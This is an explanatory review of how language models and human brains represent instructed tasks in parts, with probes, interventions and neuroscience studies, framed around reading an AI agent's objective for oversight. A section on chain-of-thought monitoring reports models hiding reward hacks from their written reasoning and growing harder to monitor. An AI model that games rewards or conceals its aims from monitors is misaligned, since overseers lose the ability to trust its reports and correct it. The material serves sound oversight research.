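# Compositional internal representations of instructed tasks and their use for monitoring goals

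## The question and the terms needed to follow it

When a person or a language model is instructed to do something new, some internal state has to represent the task until it is finished. Researchers call this representation compositional if it consists of reusable parts, such as an operation and the thing it applies to, and conjunctive if it is one pattern specific to the whole combination. Neuroscientists study the difference because people can often perform a task correctly the first time they hear it described, an ability psychologists call rapid instructed task learning. The difference matters for oversight in AI safety because, if a model represents its task in parts and a person can read those parts from inside the model, that person might be able to read the model's objective while it works.

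An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it operates by writing commands. In this example, the tools give it access to a folder that contains a report and a draft. One user types "archive the report and delete the draft". Another types "archive the draft and delete the report". The two instructions use the same seven words, and they name the same operations (what the agent should do), archive and delete, and the same arguments (what the operations apply to), the report and the draft. They differ only in their binding, which is whatever records which argument goes with which operation, so an agent that swapped the binding would delete the file the user wanted archived.

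Suppose an overseer has four detectors reading the agent's internal state, one for each operation and one for each argument. All four respond to both instructions. Adding together one list of numbers for each part would also give the same sum both times. The overseer would know roughly what the agent was doing but not which file it was about to delete, so detecting the parts is of little use without knowing how they are paired.

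The overseer also needs to know whether the task described is the one that produces the agent's commands. The model can accurately represent the instructed task (the one in the prompt) while something else determines what the agent does next, such as an order hidden in a web page it has opened or a tendency left over from training. The current objective is whatever task or aim controls the output now, and it may differ from the instructed task.

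### From prompt to output

The transformer is the standard design for language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains it by following a single token through the network. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The embedding doesn't yet reflect the neighbouring words, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about loans as in one about fishing.

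The list then passes through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and works with lists of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at a single position. Each of these components reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result to the list rather than replacing it. Researchers call the running total at a position its residual stream. The final list is therefore the embedding plus every contribution from the heads and feed-forward networks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out the whole computation as a sum of this kind.

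An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, converts the results into weights that add up to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the current position. If the sentence has already mentioned water, mud and fish, a head can carry that information about the riverside to the position of "bank".

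Attention heads can draw only on the current position and earlier ones, which limits where a task can be read. Both instructions about the files begin with "archive the". If the text before those words is also the same, the numbers at those two positions are identical in every layer, so the instructions can't be distinguished there. At "delete", the model has received the first file name but not the second. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

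At that last position, a final step converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next. Later tokens cannot alter what the network computed at earlier positions, so the model saves the keys and values from those positions in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them, and the heads at each new position read from it. An agent may be thousands of tokens into its work when it issues a command to delete something. Any information it still uses from the user's sentence at that point reaches it through the cache, so the cache is a second place to look for a representation of the task, alongside the residual stream at the newest position.

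### What probes and interventions can establish

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. Activations change with every prompt, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training. Nobody can tell what a list of, say, 4,096 numbers represents just by looking at it, so researchers use probes.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. To build one for the operation "delete", a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the activation at a chosen layer and position, labels each activation by whether the prompt called for a deletion, and fits a simple function that predicts the label. The function is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The fitting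 finds one direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a new activation lies. This method suits the hypothesis, which Beckmann and Queloz set out at length, that models encode features of their input as directions. They also explain that a model can encode more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes some interference, so a probe for deleting might also respond a little to archiving.

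A probe that succeeds on new prompts shows that the activations contain the property in a form that a simple function can extract. The function must be simple because a complicated enough classifier could work out the property from any activation that preserved the prompt. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, observe that the complicated classifier's success would largely be a fact about the input data. They therefore ask, even when the probe is linear, whether an equally simple function could read the property directly from the input. For the two instructions it very likely could, because the prompt contains the word "delete" and a probe at that position may only be recognising the word.

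A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. A network could encode the user's request to delete the draft in a form the probe can read, yet compute its next command from something else. Even a probe that is always right can be decoding a fact that has no effect on the output. The same limit applies to any study that decodes information from a system, including studies of brains.

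To find out what an activation does, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they save an activation from a run on one prompt, substitute it for the corresponding activation in a run on a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which transplanting the output of one feed-forward network changes the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France". With the agent, a researcher could save the activation at the last word of "archive the draft and delete the report", copy it into a run on the other instruction, and see whether the agent now deletes the report. If it does, something in that activation controls which file the agent deletes.

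This still leaves open what that something is, because the copy carries over everything in the activation at once. A narrower intervention exchanges only the component along one direction. Let *h* be the activation in the run under study, *h′* the saved one, and *u* a direction of length one. The patched activation is then

*h* − (*h*·*u*)*u* + (*h′*·*u*)*u*

which removes the original component along *u*, inserts the saved one, and leaves everything else as it was. A researcher can take *u* from a probe and so test whether the direction that carries the information also affects what the model does.

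Researchers can also amplify a direction without copying anything, which is called steering. In the best-known case, recounted by Beckmann and Queloz, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that reached its strongest values only for that bridge. These observations showed only a correlation. When the researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the bridge.

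Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing activations with zeros or noise can push a network away from the activations it normally produces, and a tenfold amplification presumably does so too. Amplification shows that the direction can change the output, but it gives less evidence about what the direction does at its normal strength. Failed interventions are also hard to interpret, because later components sometimes compensate for a change upstream. Intervening on something the model uses may therefore barely change the output.

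### Why look inside a model that writes out its reasoning

All of this is laborious, and it is far easier to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that current models commonly write out in ordinary language before they act. If an agent writes "I should delete the draft and keep the report", that one line apparently gives the operations, the arguments and the binding.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common to have a second language model review an agent's commands, its written reasoning or both, and block an action before it does harm. In the two-file example, the commands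 alone might be enough, since a monitor could intercept a command to delete the report. But many commands fit more than one purpose. An agent that copies the report to an outside server could be archiving it or stealing it, and the monitor has to rely on the written reasoning to tell which.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning, while conceding that this misses some misbehaviour. They also thought the method might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes one way it can break. To estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing run in which it had done so. The share of reward hacks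 (solutions that earn a good score without doing the task as intended) that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Over the same period, hacking-related words in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behavior got worse. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones among them rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and contributed to no production model, so it provides little evidence of how silent Gemini 4 Argon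 itself might be about hacking.

Developers can choose not to train on the reasoning, but other pressures on monitorability come with progress in AI. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better base models and some architecture changes improve problem-solving without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Taylor and colleagues, who test frontier models before release, find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than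 they had expected.

Activations are attractive in this situation because the model has to compute them whether or not it writes anything down. But training can also change them. If a developer penalised a model every time a probe responded, the probe might well no longer be able to read it.

### Three questions about a task inside a model

The question is whether the model represents an instructed task in parts. Correct behaviour cannot settle this. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, without containing anything that deserves to count as a model of the game. Likewise, an agent that follows both instructions about the files without error might have a separate internal pattern for each. If it represents the instructions in parts, whatever marks "delete" in instructions about drafts should also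 mark it in instructions about reports. Researchers can check this with a held-out combination test, in which they fit a probe or an intervention on some combinations and try it on others.

Detecting a task representation with a probe does not show that the task controls behaviour, because a model that understands an instruction will represent it whether or not it complies. A different instruction might control the behaviour, or a standing aim might, meaning one that the system pursues across many prompts and tasks.

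Whether an overseer can use the parts of a task representation may depend on whether the overseer is monitoring or auditing. Monitoring means checking a system's current objective while it runs, and the overseer can compare that objective with the user's instruction. Auditing means investigating a system, usually before or outside use, for aims that its overseers do not know about. An auditor has no such instruction for comparison and may not know which operations and arguments to train a probe for.

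## What makes a task representation compositional

Defining a compositional representation as one made of reusable parts conflates several conditions, some of which can hold without the others. To separate them, suppose a model can perform four tasks: archive the report, archive the draft, delete the report and delete the draft.

### Five conditions

The easiest condition to meet is that separate probes can read the parts, with one distinguishing deleting from archiving and another the draft from the report. A model with four units, one for each task in the order just given, would meet it. "Delete the report" is then (0, 0, 1, 0) and "delete the draft" is (0, 0, 0, 1). A probe that adds the last two numbers detects deletion without error, even though no unit is active in both states.

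A probe fitted on the two report tasks alone would give weight only to the first and third units. Both units are zero in the draft tasks, so the probe could not distinguish deleting the draft from archiving it. The parts of a compositional representation must therefore keep the same form in every combination.

Even when each part of a task is represented the same way in every combination, changing one part can interfere with reading another. Whether it does depends partly on what reads them. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and "archive the report" is (0, 0). Changing the file to the draft always adds (0, 1), and changing the operation to delete always adds (1, 0.8). A file probe fitted on the two archiving tasks will treat a second number above 0.5 as meaning the draft. It will therefore misclassify "delete the report", which is (1, 0.8), as a task about the draft. A component that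 subtracted 0.8 times the first number from the second before reading it would identify the file correctly.

Binding becomes a separate condition once an instruction contains two operations and two arguments. An agent could represent all four parts stably and without interference but not encode which operation applies to which argument.

Finally, the parts and their binding have to cause the behaviour. In *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, Cao and Wang (2026) built models to fail this condition. They trained T5, a language model in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output, to translate sentences into formulas that record who did what to whom. In some control versions, they kept the encoder's representation but weakened the decoder's access to it, for example to a quarter of its normal strength. The roles could still be read from the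 encoder, but the decoder used them much less.

Cao and Wang also assembled 41 cases in which they knew whether the model used the representation in question. The model did not use it in 34 of them, and assuming that a readable representation is used gave the wrong verdict in 13 of those 34. Relying on interventions without checking for side effects gave 7 wrong verdicts. Their full procedure, which combines probes, interventions and controls, gave 1 wrong verdict but returned no verdict in 6 of the 41 cases.

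Correct behaviour does not establish these conditions, since even the model with one unit per task could perform all four tasks flawlessly.

### Additive, conjunctive and bound codes

The simplest way to build a task from parts is to add them, a model that researchers have tested on coding tasks. If Z is the activation that represents the task, then

Z = Z₀ + Z_operation + Z_argument

where Z₀ is whatever all the tasks share, and each operation and each argument contributes a fixed vector. With 20 operations and 50 arguments, 70 such vectors cover 1,000 tasks.

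If Z₀ is zero and each word has its own unit, in the order archive, delete, report, draft, then "archive the report" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and "delete the draft" is (0, 1, 0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1, 1, 1). The swapped instructions, "archive the draft" and "delete the report", are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have the same sum, so the sum alone doesn't determine which file to delete. The additive code is adequate for one operation and one argument, since they can pair up in only one way, but it fails as soon as one activation has to hold two pairs.

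Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), described the same failure while criticising neural-network models of the mind. They considered a proposal to represent a belief as a set of features. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would consist of "John as agent", "loves", "Mary as patient" and three similar features for Bill and Sally. But the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has exactly the same features. Labelling the roles doesn't help, because "Mary as patient" doesn't specify whether somebody loves or hates her.

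An obvious repair is to have a feature for each whole combination, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary. This is a conjunctive code:

Z = C(operation, argument)

where C is a lookup table that holds an unrelated vector for each pair. With one unit per task, the original instruction about the files becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the swapped one (0, 1, 1, 0), so the model can tell them apart. The cost is that 20 operations and 50 arguments now require 1,000 vectors, and a component that has learned to respond to "delete the report" has learned nothing about "delete the draft". For beliefs, Fodor and Pylyshyn reckoned that the number of primitive features would approach the number of sentences in the language.

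Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered them with a code that has reusable parts and also records the binding. To represent a pairing, the network multiplies every number in one part by every number in the other. An operation vector of *n* numbers and an argument vector of *m* numbers give a table of *n* × *m* products, called their tensor product and written with the sign ⊗. The tables for several pairings then add up:

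Z = operation₁ ⊗ argument₁ + operation₂ ⊗ argument₂

Let the vectors for the actions archive and delete be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the vectors for the objects report and draft also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tensor product archive ⊗ report is then a matrix with a 1 where the archive row meets the report column and 0s elsewhere. Each of the other three pairings has its 1 in a different cell.

| Row | Original instruction: report | Original instruction: draft | Swapped instruction: report | Swapped instruction: draft |
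|---|---|---|---|---|
| archive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| delete | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original instruction gives the identity matrix, and the swapped one gives the same matrix with its columns exchanged. To find the file to delete, the network multiplies the matrix by the vector for delete, (0, 1), which selects the bottom row. That row is (0, 1), the draft, for the original instruction and (1, 0), the report, for the swapped one.

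Smolensky proves that this recovery can be exact whenever the operation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. They need not be at right angles. If delete were (0.6, 0.8), it would overlap with archive, and multiplying the original instruction by delete would return (0.6, 1). This is the draft at full strength plus the report at 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the two operations. Multiplying instead by (0, 1.25), which gives zero with archive and one with delete, would return only the draft.

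The choice of what to bind matters as much as the multiplication. Smolensky shows that if a network binds letters to the slots "first position" and "second position", the sum of the pairs *ab* and *cd* is the same as the sum of *ad* and *cb*. Similarly, an agent that bound its files to a general argument slot, rather than to particular operations, could not recover which file went with which operation.

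In the smallest example, the bound and conjunctive codes consist of the same numbers, because each of the four cells corresponds to one task. They differ in how the rest of the network uses them. A network that multiplies by the vector for delete can recover a file it has never seen paired with delete, given only a vector for the file, whereas a lookup table needs a new entry for that pair. Whether a representation is compositional therefore depends partly on how it is written and read.

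### The systematicity argument

A conjunctive code is perfectly workable for four tasks, so it takes an argument to show that a capable system must use something else. Fodor and Pylyshyn's was aimed at connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple connected units, from which today's language models descend. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John".
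2. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought that it expresses, so the ability to have one of these thoughts comes with the ability to have the other.
3. Having a thought means being in a state that represents something, as connectionists agree.
4. The two abilities come together because the two representations consist of the same parts, differently arranged, and nobody has offered another explanation.
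5. Connectionist representations have no such parts. A link between two units means that one affects the other, not that one is a constituent of the other.
6. So, at the level at which its states represent things, the mind is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast native speakers with a tourist who memorises a phrase book. The tourist can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that it is raining. Native speakers never have gaps like that. To explain why thoughts built from the same parts are also related in meaning, Fodor and Pylyshyn add the assumption that each word makes approximately the same contribution to every sentence in which it occurs. Idioms are an exception that supports it, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket". The condition that each part keep its form across combinations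 comes from this assumption.

Systematic abilities are weaker evidence for shared parts than they seem. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's objection that a Turing machine can have separate symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears, and build complex representations from them, without being able to build every rearrangement. Its program might produce "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Shared parts make systematic abilities possible, but something else has to guarantee them, and this is as much a problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbols as for networks.

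In his reply, Smolensky disputes the fifth premise, since tensor products give a network something very like constituents. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) summarises the debate that followed. Tim van Gelder held that a representation is compositional if general, reliable processes can build it from its constituents and recover them from it, even if the constituents are not literally present in the whole. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that constituents that are not present cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why thought is systematic.

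For the purposes of oversight, the dispute about causes can be tested by experiment. If replacing one constituent changes the output accordingly, that constituent has enough causal power for oversight, however its presence is explained. Cao and Wang ran such experiments on a normally trained T5, with test sentences that included pairs in which the two people exchange roles. Intervening on the signal that records who fills which role changed the model's output formulas more than matched control interventions did. The model also parsed every held-out sentence correctly, including passives with a relative clause, a combination absent from its training. The sentences were templated and the models were small, but the results count against the claim that a network cannot both have structured representations and use them.

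Even so, systematic behaviour does not show that a model has such representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, while most machine-learning benchmarks inspired by them measure only behaviour. One of these benchmarks, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", that a model must turn into sequences of actions. In its easiest version, the designers set aside a random share of the commands for testing. Even when they withheld 98% of the training commands, each test command without an "and" still appeared in the training data about eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues also cite work showing that models can do well on SCAN by using simple modelling tricks, without structured representations.

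They recommend grading such tests by how far the new combinations depart from training, using levels Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations in which every word is in a position it occupied in training. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training. A model trained on "archive the report" and "delete the draft" needs only weak systematicity to handle "delete the report".

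### Testing whether the parts recur

The held-out combination test is the direct way to find out whether a part keeps its form. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned it into a standard measure called cross-condition generalisation performance. This is a linear probe's accuracy on combinations left out of its training, averaged over the possible ways of splitting the combinations into training and test sets. The usual test on new trials is much less demanding, because the probe has already seen every combination.

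Researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. Probes on the network's last hidden layer could read all 35 almost perfectly when fitted on examples of all eight digits. When some digits were left out of the fitting, only the probes for the two trained groupings generalised to them. The success of an ordinary probe is therefore very weak evidence of which variables the network has organised its representation around.

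The parallelism score, also from Bernardi and colleagues, measures the geometry without testing a classifier. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, extended it to rules with more than two possible values and applied it to brain scans of people. For one change of rule, such as from archive to delete, the researcher subtracts the activation before the change from the activation after it, once for each context, to get change vectors *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. The score is the mean cosine over all pairs of contexts:

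PS = mean of cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) for *i* ≠ *j*

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose that changing archive to delete adds (2, 0) when the file is the report, (2, 1) when it is the draft and (1, 2) when it is a log. The cosine is 0.89 for the report and the draft, 0.80 for the draft and the log, and 0.45 for the report and the log, so the score is their average, 0.71. If the model added the same vector every time, the score would be 1. Unrelated vectors in a large network are nearly at right angles, so a conjunctive code with a random pattern for each task would score close to 0.

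High parallelism usually goes with good generalisation but doesn't guarantee it. In the example where deleting always added (1, 0.8), the parallelism score is 1 for both the operation and the file, yet the file probe fitted on archiving tasks classified both deletion tasks as draft tasks, which is no better than guessing. The score also ignores length, because it is based on cosines. If deletion added ten times as much for one file as for another, the score would still be 1, but a researcher who copied the shift from one task to the other would badly misjudge its size.

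The held-out combination test can also mislead, because a probe that only recognises the word "delete" will generalise to new files. Varying the wording makes this less likely. Neither measure changes the activations, so neither can show that the model uses what they detect.

The most serious gap in both tests is that they don't check binding, which is whether a code represents which operation goes with which argument. The additive code has a parallelism score of exactly 1 for both operations and arguments, and it passes held-out combination tests when the directions of its parts don't interfere. Yet it gives the same vector, (1, 1, 1, 1), for both instructions about the files. An experiment that presents one operation and one argument at a time can't reveal this problem, because they can be paired in only one way.

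A low score does not rule out structure either. In the tensor-product code, the two change vectors for deletion are (delete − archive) ⊗ report and (delete − archive) ⊗ draft, and the cosine between them equals the cosine between report and draft. In the worked example, the vectors for the two files are orthogonal, so the score is 0, the same as for an arbitrary lookup table, even though the network can recover either file exactly.

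Additive analogies, such as king minus queen resembling man minus woman, are similarly ambiguous. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested them on models trained to encode short sequences of digits. For example, the representation of 2 1 7, minus that of 3 1 0, plus that of 3 5 0, should be close to that of 2 5 7. The nearest candidate was the correct one 99.2% of the time. The paper shows, mathematically and by experiment, that tensor-product structure can produce this regularity. Tensor-product representations are sums of bound pairs, so additivity does not show that representations lack binding.

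### Generalising and keeping combinations apart

The additive code fails at binding because of the very property that lets it generalise. If changing archive to delete has the same effect on both files, then

Z(delete, report) − Z(archive, report) = Z(delete, draft) − Z(archive, draft)

Moving the negative terms across gives

Z(delete, report) + Z(archive, draft) = Z(delete, draft) + Z(archive, report)

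The left side represents the swapped instruction and the right side represents the original. So if the parallelism is exact and the lengths are equal, a model that adds its task representations together must represent both instructions identically.

The same equation limits what a linear readout can do with single tasks. Suppose an overseer forbids "delete the report" and "archive the draft", permits the other two tasks, and wants an alarm that responds only to the forbidden ones. A linear alarm gives each task a score, and the equation makes the two forbidden scores add up to the same total as the two permitted scores. The forbidden scores therefore can't both be above the alarm's threshold while the permitted scores are both below it. Logicians call this pattern of forbidden and permitted tasks exclusive or. Bernardi and colleagues picture the four tasks as corners of a square, where a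 straight line can separate two adjacent corners from the other two but can't separate the diagonal pairs.

A network can avoid this by adding responses to particular combinations. In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to more than one variable. A neuron that adds up separate responses to the operation and the file has linear mixed selectivity, which leaves the square flat. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixed selectivity as a response to a combination that is not the sum of the responses to its parts. The extreme case is the grandmother cell, which responds to only one combination.

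Suppose the four tasks begin as the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where deletion adds 1 to the first number and the draft adds 1 to the second. We then add a third number that is 0.5 for "delete the draft" and 0 for everything else. The original instruction now sums to (1, 1, 0.5) and the swapped one to (1, 1, 0), so they can be told apart. The alarm also becomes possible, because the first number plus the second, minus four times the third, is 1 for both forbidden tasks and 0 for both permitted ones. The parallelism score for the operation falls only from 1 to 0.89. The remaining drawback is that the alarm multiplies any error in the third number by four.

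Bernardi and colleagues measure how many distinctions a representation supports by its shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear probes over all the ways of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. They measured it in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. The correct responses and rewards sometimes changed without warning for all four images at once, so the monkeys had to keep track of which of the two sets of rules, or contexts, was in force. The four images and two contexts gave eight conditions and, as with the digits, 35 equal splits.

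The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Around the time an image appeared, before the neurons had responded to it, average accuracy over the 35 splits was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas, higher than a perfectly factorised code would give. Context and the value of the previous trial still passed the held-out combination test in all three. The neurons kept many combinations distinct while representing a few important variables in a common form, as in the slightly distorted square.

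The common form was temporary. After the image appeared, a probe could still decode the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but it generalised no better than chance. An overseer who validates a probe at one moment of a task therefore cannot safely assume that it will generalise at another.

Bernardi and colleagues also report that generalisation for context was significantly worse on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, whereas ordinary decoding was not. This would suggest that behaviour depends on the format of the information as well as its presence, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds. In the prefrontal areas, the average drops were almost the same (0.069 and 0.065 for generalisation, 0.063 and 0.053 for decoding), and the decoding estimates were much noisier. The result is also a correlation, so it can't show that a change in geometry caused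 the mistakes.

Intermediate geometries can also support binding. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, recorded from five reward-related brain regions while macaques chose between risky offers. The monkeys had to remember how much each offer was worth and which side it was on. The neurons encoded the values of left and right offers along different but overlapping sets of directions. The researchers calculate that these sets were separate enough to tie each value to its side and overlapped enough to preserve information about value in general.

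In the tensor-product code, this overlap is adjustable. Suppose every operation and file vector has length one and the operations are at right angles, and let *c* be the cosine between the vectors for report and draft. A deletion probe fitted on report tasks then responds to draft tasks at *c* times its original strength, and the parallelism score for the operation is also *c*. The distance between the original instruction and the swapped one is proportional to √(2 − 2*c*). When *c* is 0, the instructions are as far apart as nonnegative overlap allows, but the probe fails on the new file. At 0.5, the probe has half its original strength and the instructions are 71% as far apart as they were at 0. At 0.9, the probe works almost as well on either file, but the distance falls to 32%, and a modest amount of noise could make the agent delete the wrong file.

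## How the human brain represents newly instructed tasks

Someone who has just heard the rules of checkers can usually start playing at once, though perhaps not well. *Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012) contrasts this ability with learning by trial and error from rewards. In its example, a learner must find the one correct pairing of four possible perceptions with four possible actions. Trial and error could take 16 attempts, whereas the instruction "point left when you see a hollow diamond" gives the answer immediately. Macaques need weeks or months of training to respond whenever two consecutive stimuli match, which a person can do after hearing one sentence.

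Correct behaviour on a new task is not enough to show that people assemble it from parts they already have, just as it is not enough for a language model, so researchers have to look at brain activity. A person can do a task for the first time only once, and a brain scan of a single attempt is very noisy. Researchers therefore generate many tasks from a few rules and pool the first attempts.

### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

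In *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts in human lateral prefrontal cortex*, Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011) made each task by combining one rule from each of three kinds. With four rules of each kind, this gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks.

| Kind of rule | What it specifies | The four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What to judge about each of two words | sweet, soft, loud, green |
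| Decision | How to combine the two judgements | same, just one, second, not second |
| Response | Which finger reports that the decision rule is satisfied | left index, left middle, right index, right middle |

In a block of the task SWEET–SAME–LEFT INDEX, the participant first sees a border that signals whether the task is new or practised. The names of the three rules then appear one at a time, for 0.8 seconds each. After a pause of two to six seconds, two words appear in turn, such as "grape" and "apple". Both are sweet, so the answer under the semantic rule is yes for each word. These answers match, which satisfies the decision rule, so the participant responds with the left index finger. If the second word had been "pillow", the answers would have differed and the correct response would have been the left middle finger. Two words for things that aren't sweet would also call for the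 index finger, because both answers would be no. After three such trials, the participant moves on to another task.

One to seven days before the scan, each participant spent two hours practising four of the tasks. The researchers chose these tasks so that each of the 12 rules appeared in exactly one of the four. The other 60 tasks were therefore new combinations of familiar rules. The 14 participants got 92% of trials right on the new tasks and 93% on the practised ones.

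Cole and colleagues lost the records of the practice sessions to a technical fault, so they measured the benefit of practice in a separate group of 28 people, who had less time to respond. This group was 58% accurate on the first trials of the tasks they practised, and later 13 percentage points more accurate on the first trials of new tasks. Practising a rule in one task evidently helped people use it in others.

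### What small decoding margins can support

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The voxels here were 3.2 millimetres across, so each measurement pooled the activity of many neurons. For each participant, Cole and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, the same tool as a linear probe, to the pattern across voxels in the lateral prefrontal cortex. This region lies on the outer side of the front of the brain, and damage to it can leave patients unable to carry out instructions they seem to understand. The classifier had to identify which of four decision rules was in force, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

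| Fitted on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, whole block | Other new tasks, whole block | 35% |
| New tasks, instruction period | Other new tasks, instruction period | 29% (left side only) |
| Practised tasks, whole block | New tasks, whole block | 31% |

In all three tests, the classifiers are evaluated on combinations that were not in their training data. This is true even of the classifiers trained on new tasks, because each new task filled only one block.

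The classifier was fitted on four practised tasks in which each decision rule came with the same semantic rule and the same response rule, so it could have separated the tasks by any of the three. If it had relied on the semantic rule, it would have scored only 20% on the new tasks, because the practised pairing recurs in 3 of the 15 new tasks that use each decision rule. Its accuracy of 31% therefore implies that it had learned something about the decision rule itself.

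The decoding might still have picked up the words on the screen, since a region that registers the word "same" would respond to it in every task. Cole and colleagues reply that the semantic and response rules also appeared as words. Yet the response rules could not be decoded from the lateral prefrontal cortex, and the semantic rules could be decoded only from its left side, mostly because of "soft". In the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch, response rules were instead easier to decode than decision rules. This is to be expected in blocks full of button presses, but it shows that the scans were good enough to detect response rules. The verbal explanation is not fully ruled out, though, because accuracy in the right lateral prefrontal cortex during the instruction period was 26%, indistinguishable from guessing, and most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere.

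With 60 new blocks per person, guessing would identify the rule in 15. An accuracy of 35% means 21 correct, and 31% means 18 or 19. Cole and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times, and the shuffled labels almost never produced averages as high as these two. This supports the claim that some part of the pattern for a decision rule recurs from task to task.

These results don't show how much of the code is compositional. An accuracy of 31% could come from a highly compositional code measured by a noisy scanner, or from a mostly task-specific code with a small common component. That accuracy is also too low to reliably identify which rule a person is following. The recurring pattern was spread across the region. Activity in the whole region could distinguish five of the six pairs of decision rules, but activity in any small sphere within it could distinguish at most two.

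The design also doesn't test binding, because every task has one rule of each kind and the three rules can combine in only one way.

### Rules that interact and rules that don't

Reverberi, Görgen and Haynes (2012), in *Compositionality of Rule Representations in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, asked people in a scanner to remember and apply either a single rule or a compound of two. Classifiers trained only on the single rules could decode the compound rules from prefrontal activity.

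Cole and colleagues object that the two rules in a compound did not interact. Their example is "If there is a house press left" together with "If there is a face press right". A person can apply either rule without consulting the other, so the brain may have stored two separate rules at once. In SWEET–SAME–LEFT INDEX, by contrast, a person must apply the semantic rule to both words before using the decision rule to compare the results.

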